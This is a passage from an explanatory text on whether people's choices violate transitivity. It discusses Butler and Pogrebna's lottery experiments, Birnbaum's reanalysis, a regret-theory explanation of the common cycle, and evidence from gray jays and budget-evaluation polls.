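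Butler and Pogrebna found more evidence in the students' rankings against the idea that students choose from changing orderings. If a student always has some ordering, even one that changes, she can rank Y first only when she prefers it to both X and Z, so students should rank Y first no more often than they choose it over Z. They chose Y over Z 35.5% of the time but ranked it first 48.5% of the time. In 97 of the 129 cases in which a student chose Z over Y from the pair, the student ranked Y above Z. Adding X seems to have changed how students compared Y and Z, so a person's pairwise preferences may not tell us what they would choose from all three.

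Birnbaum doubted Butler and Pogrebna's methods, but when he reanalysed their data with the true-and-error model, he found convincing evidence of real cycles in three of the eleven sets. He estimated that 51% of students had the cycle in the set above, and 34% and 38% in the other two. The average over all eleven sets was 18%, much higher than in earlier studies. The model fitted the 34% and 38% sets reasonably well, but it fitted the 51% set poorly, because many more students gave up the cycle after the first round than took it up. Ranking the lotteries may have led them to reconsider.

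His reanalysis counted just as heavily against the likelier-winner rule. In eight of the eleven sets, anyone who follows the rule must have the cycle it predicts. But in the three sets with convincing evidence of cycles, no student repeated the predicted cycle. Over the whole experiment, the students' most common preferences ranked the certain payment first and the riskiest lottery last, an ordering the rule cannot explain either.

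The common cycle is closer to what regret theory predicts. Suppose a student compares the prizes in the order the table lists them, as if £27 from Z always came with £15 from X and £10 from Y. Suppose also that the utility of a prize is its amount to the power 0.4, and that she raises differences in utility to the power 1.3, which gives large differences extra weight. When she adds up the three comparisons for each pair, she prefers Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z.

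But the lotteries paid off independently, so the students had no good reason to match the prizes like this. Birnbaum points out that this kind of theory would not have allowed the common cycle if they had considered every combination of prizes. A new experiment could test the explanation by listing the same prizes in a different order. If the students were matching prizes by position, their choices should change.

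The cycles depended heavily on the exact prizes. Butler and Pogrebna included another set that differed from the one above only in that the lowest prizes of X and Z were roughly swapped, to £5 and £3, and Z's top prize rose to £30. The number of cycles over both rounds fell from 119 out of 200 to 42. They had first tested the original set in a pilot study, in which 19 of 27 people gave a cycle. The pilot does not cast doubt on the main result, since they tested the set again in the full experiment, but it does mean that 59% is not an estimate of how often people choose in cycles in general. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that many people choose in cycles among certain carefully designed lotteries, and few do among Tversky's gambles.

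### Choices other than gambles

There is much less evidence about other kinds of choice. The strongest exception to transitivity that Regenwetter and colleagues found in other researchers' data came from gray jays. Four of the 12 birds in a 2001 experiment by Thomas Waite violated the triangle inequalities significantly, compared with none of five people in another study with many repetitions. But animals can choose in cycles without having cyclic preferences, as in the example of the bird with ten minutes to feed.

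In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) asked Israeli voters how they would ideally divide a public budget, then had them choose between pairs of other budgets. They compared the choices with five standard formulas for rating a budget given a voter's ideal. For each formula, there was at least one poll in which fewer than a quarter of participants followed it 90% of the time.

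Anyone who followed one of these formulas would have an ordering, because the formula gives every budget a number. But a voter who followed none of the five may still have no cycle. Many participants cared more about some departments than others, or judged a cut differently from an increase of the same size, and a voter can do both and still have an ordering.
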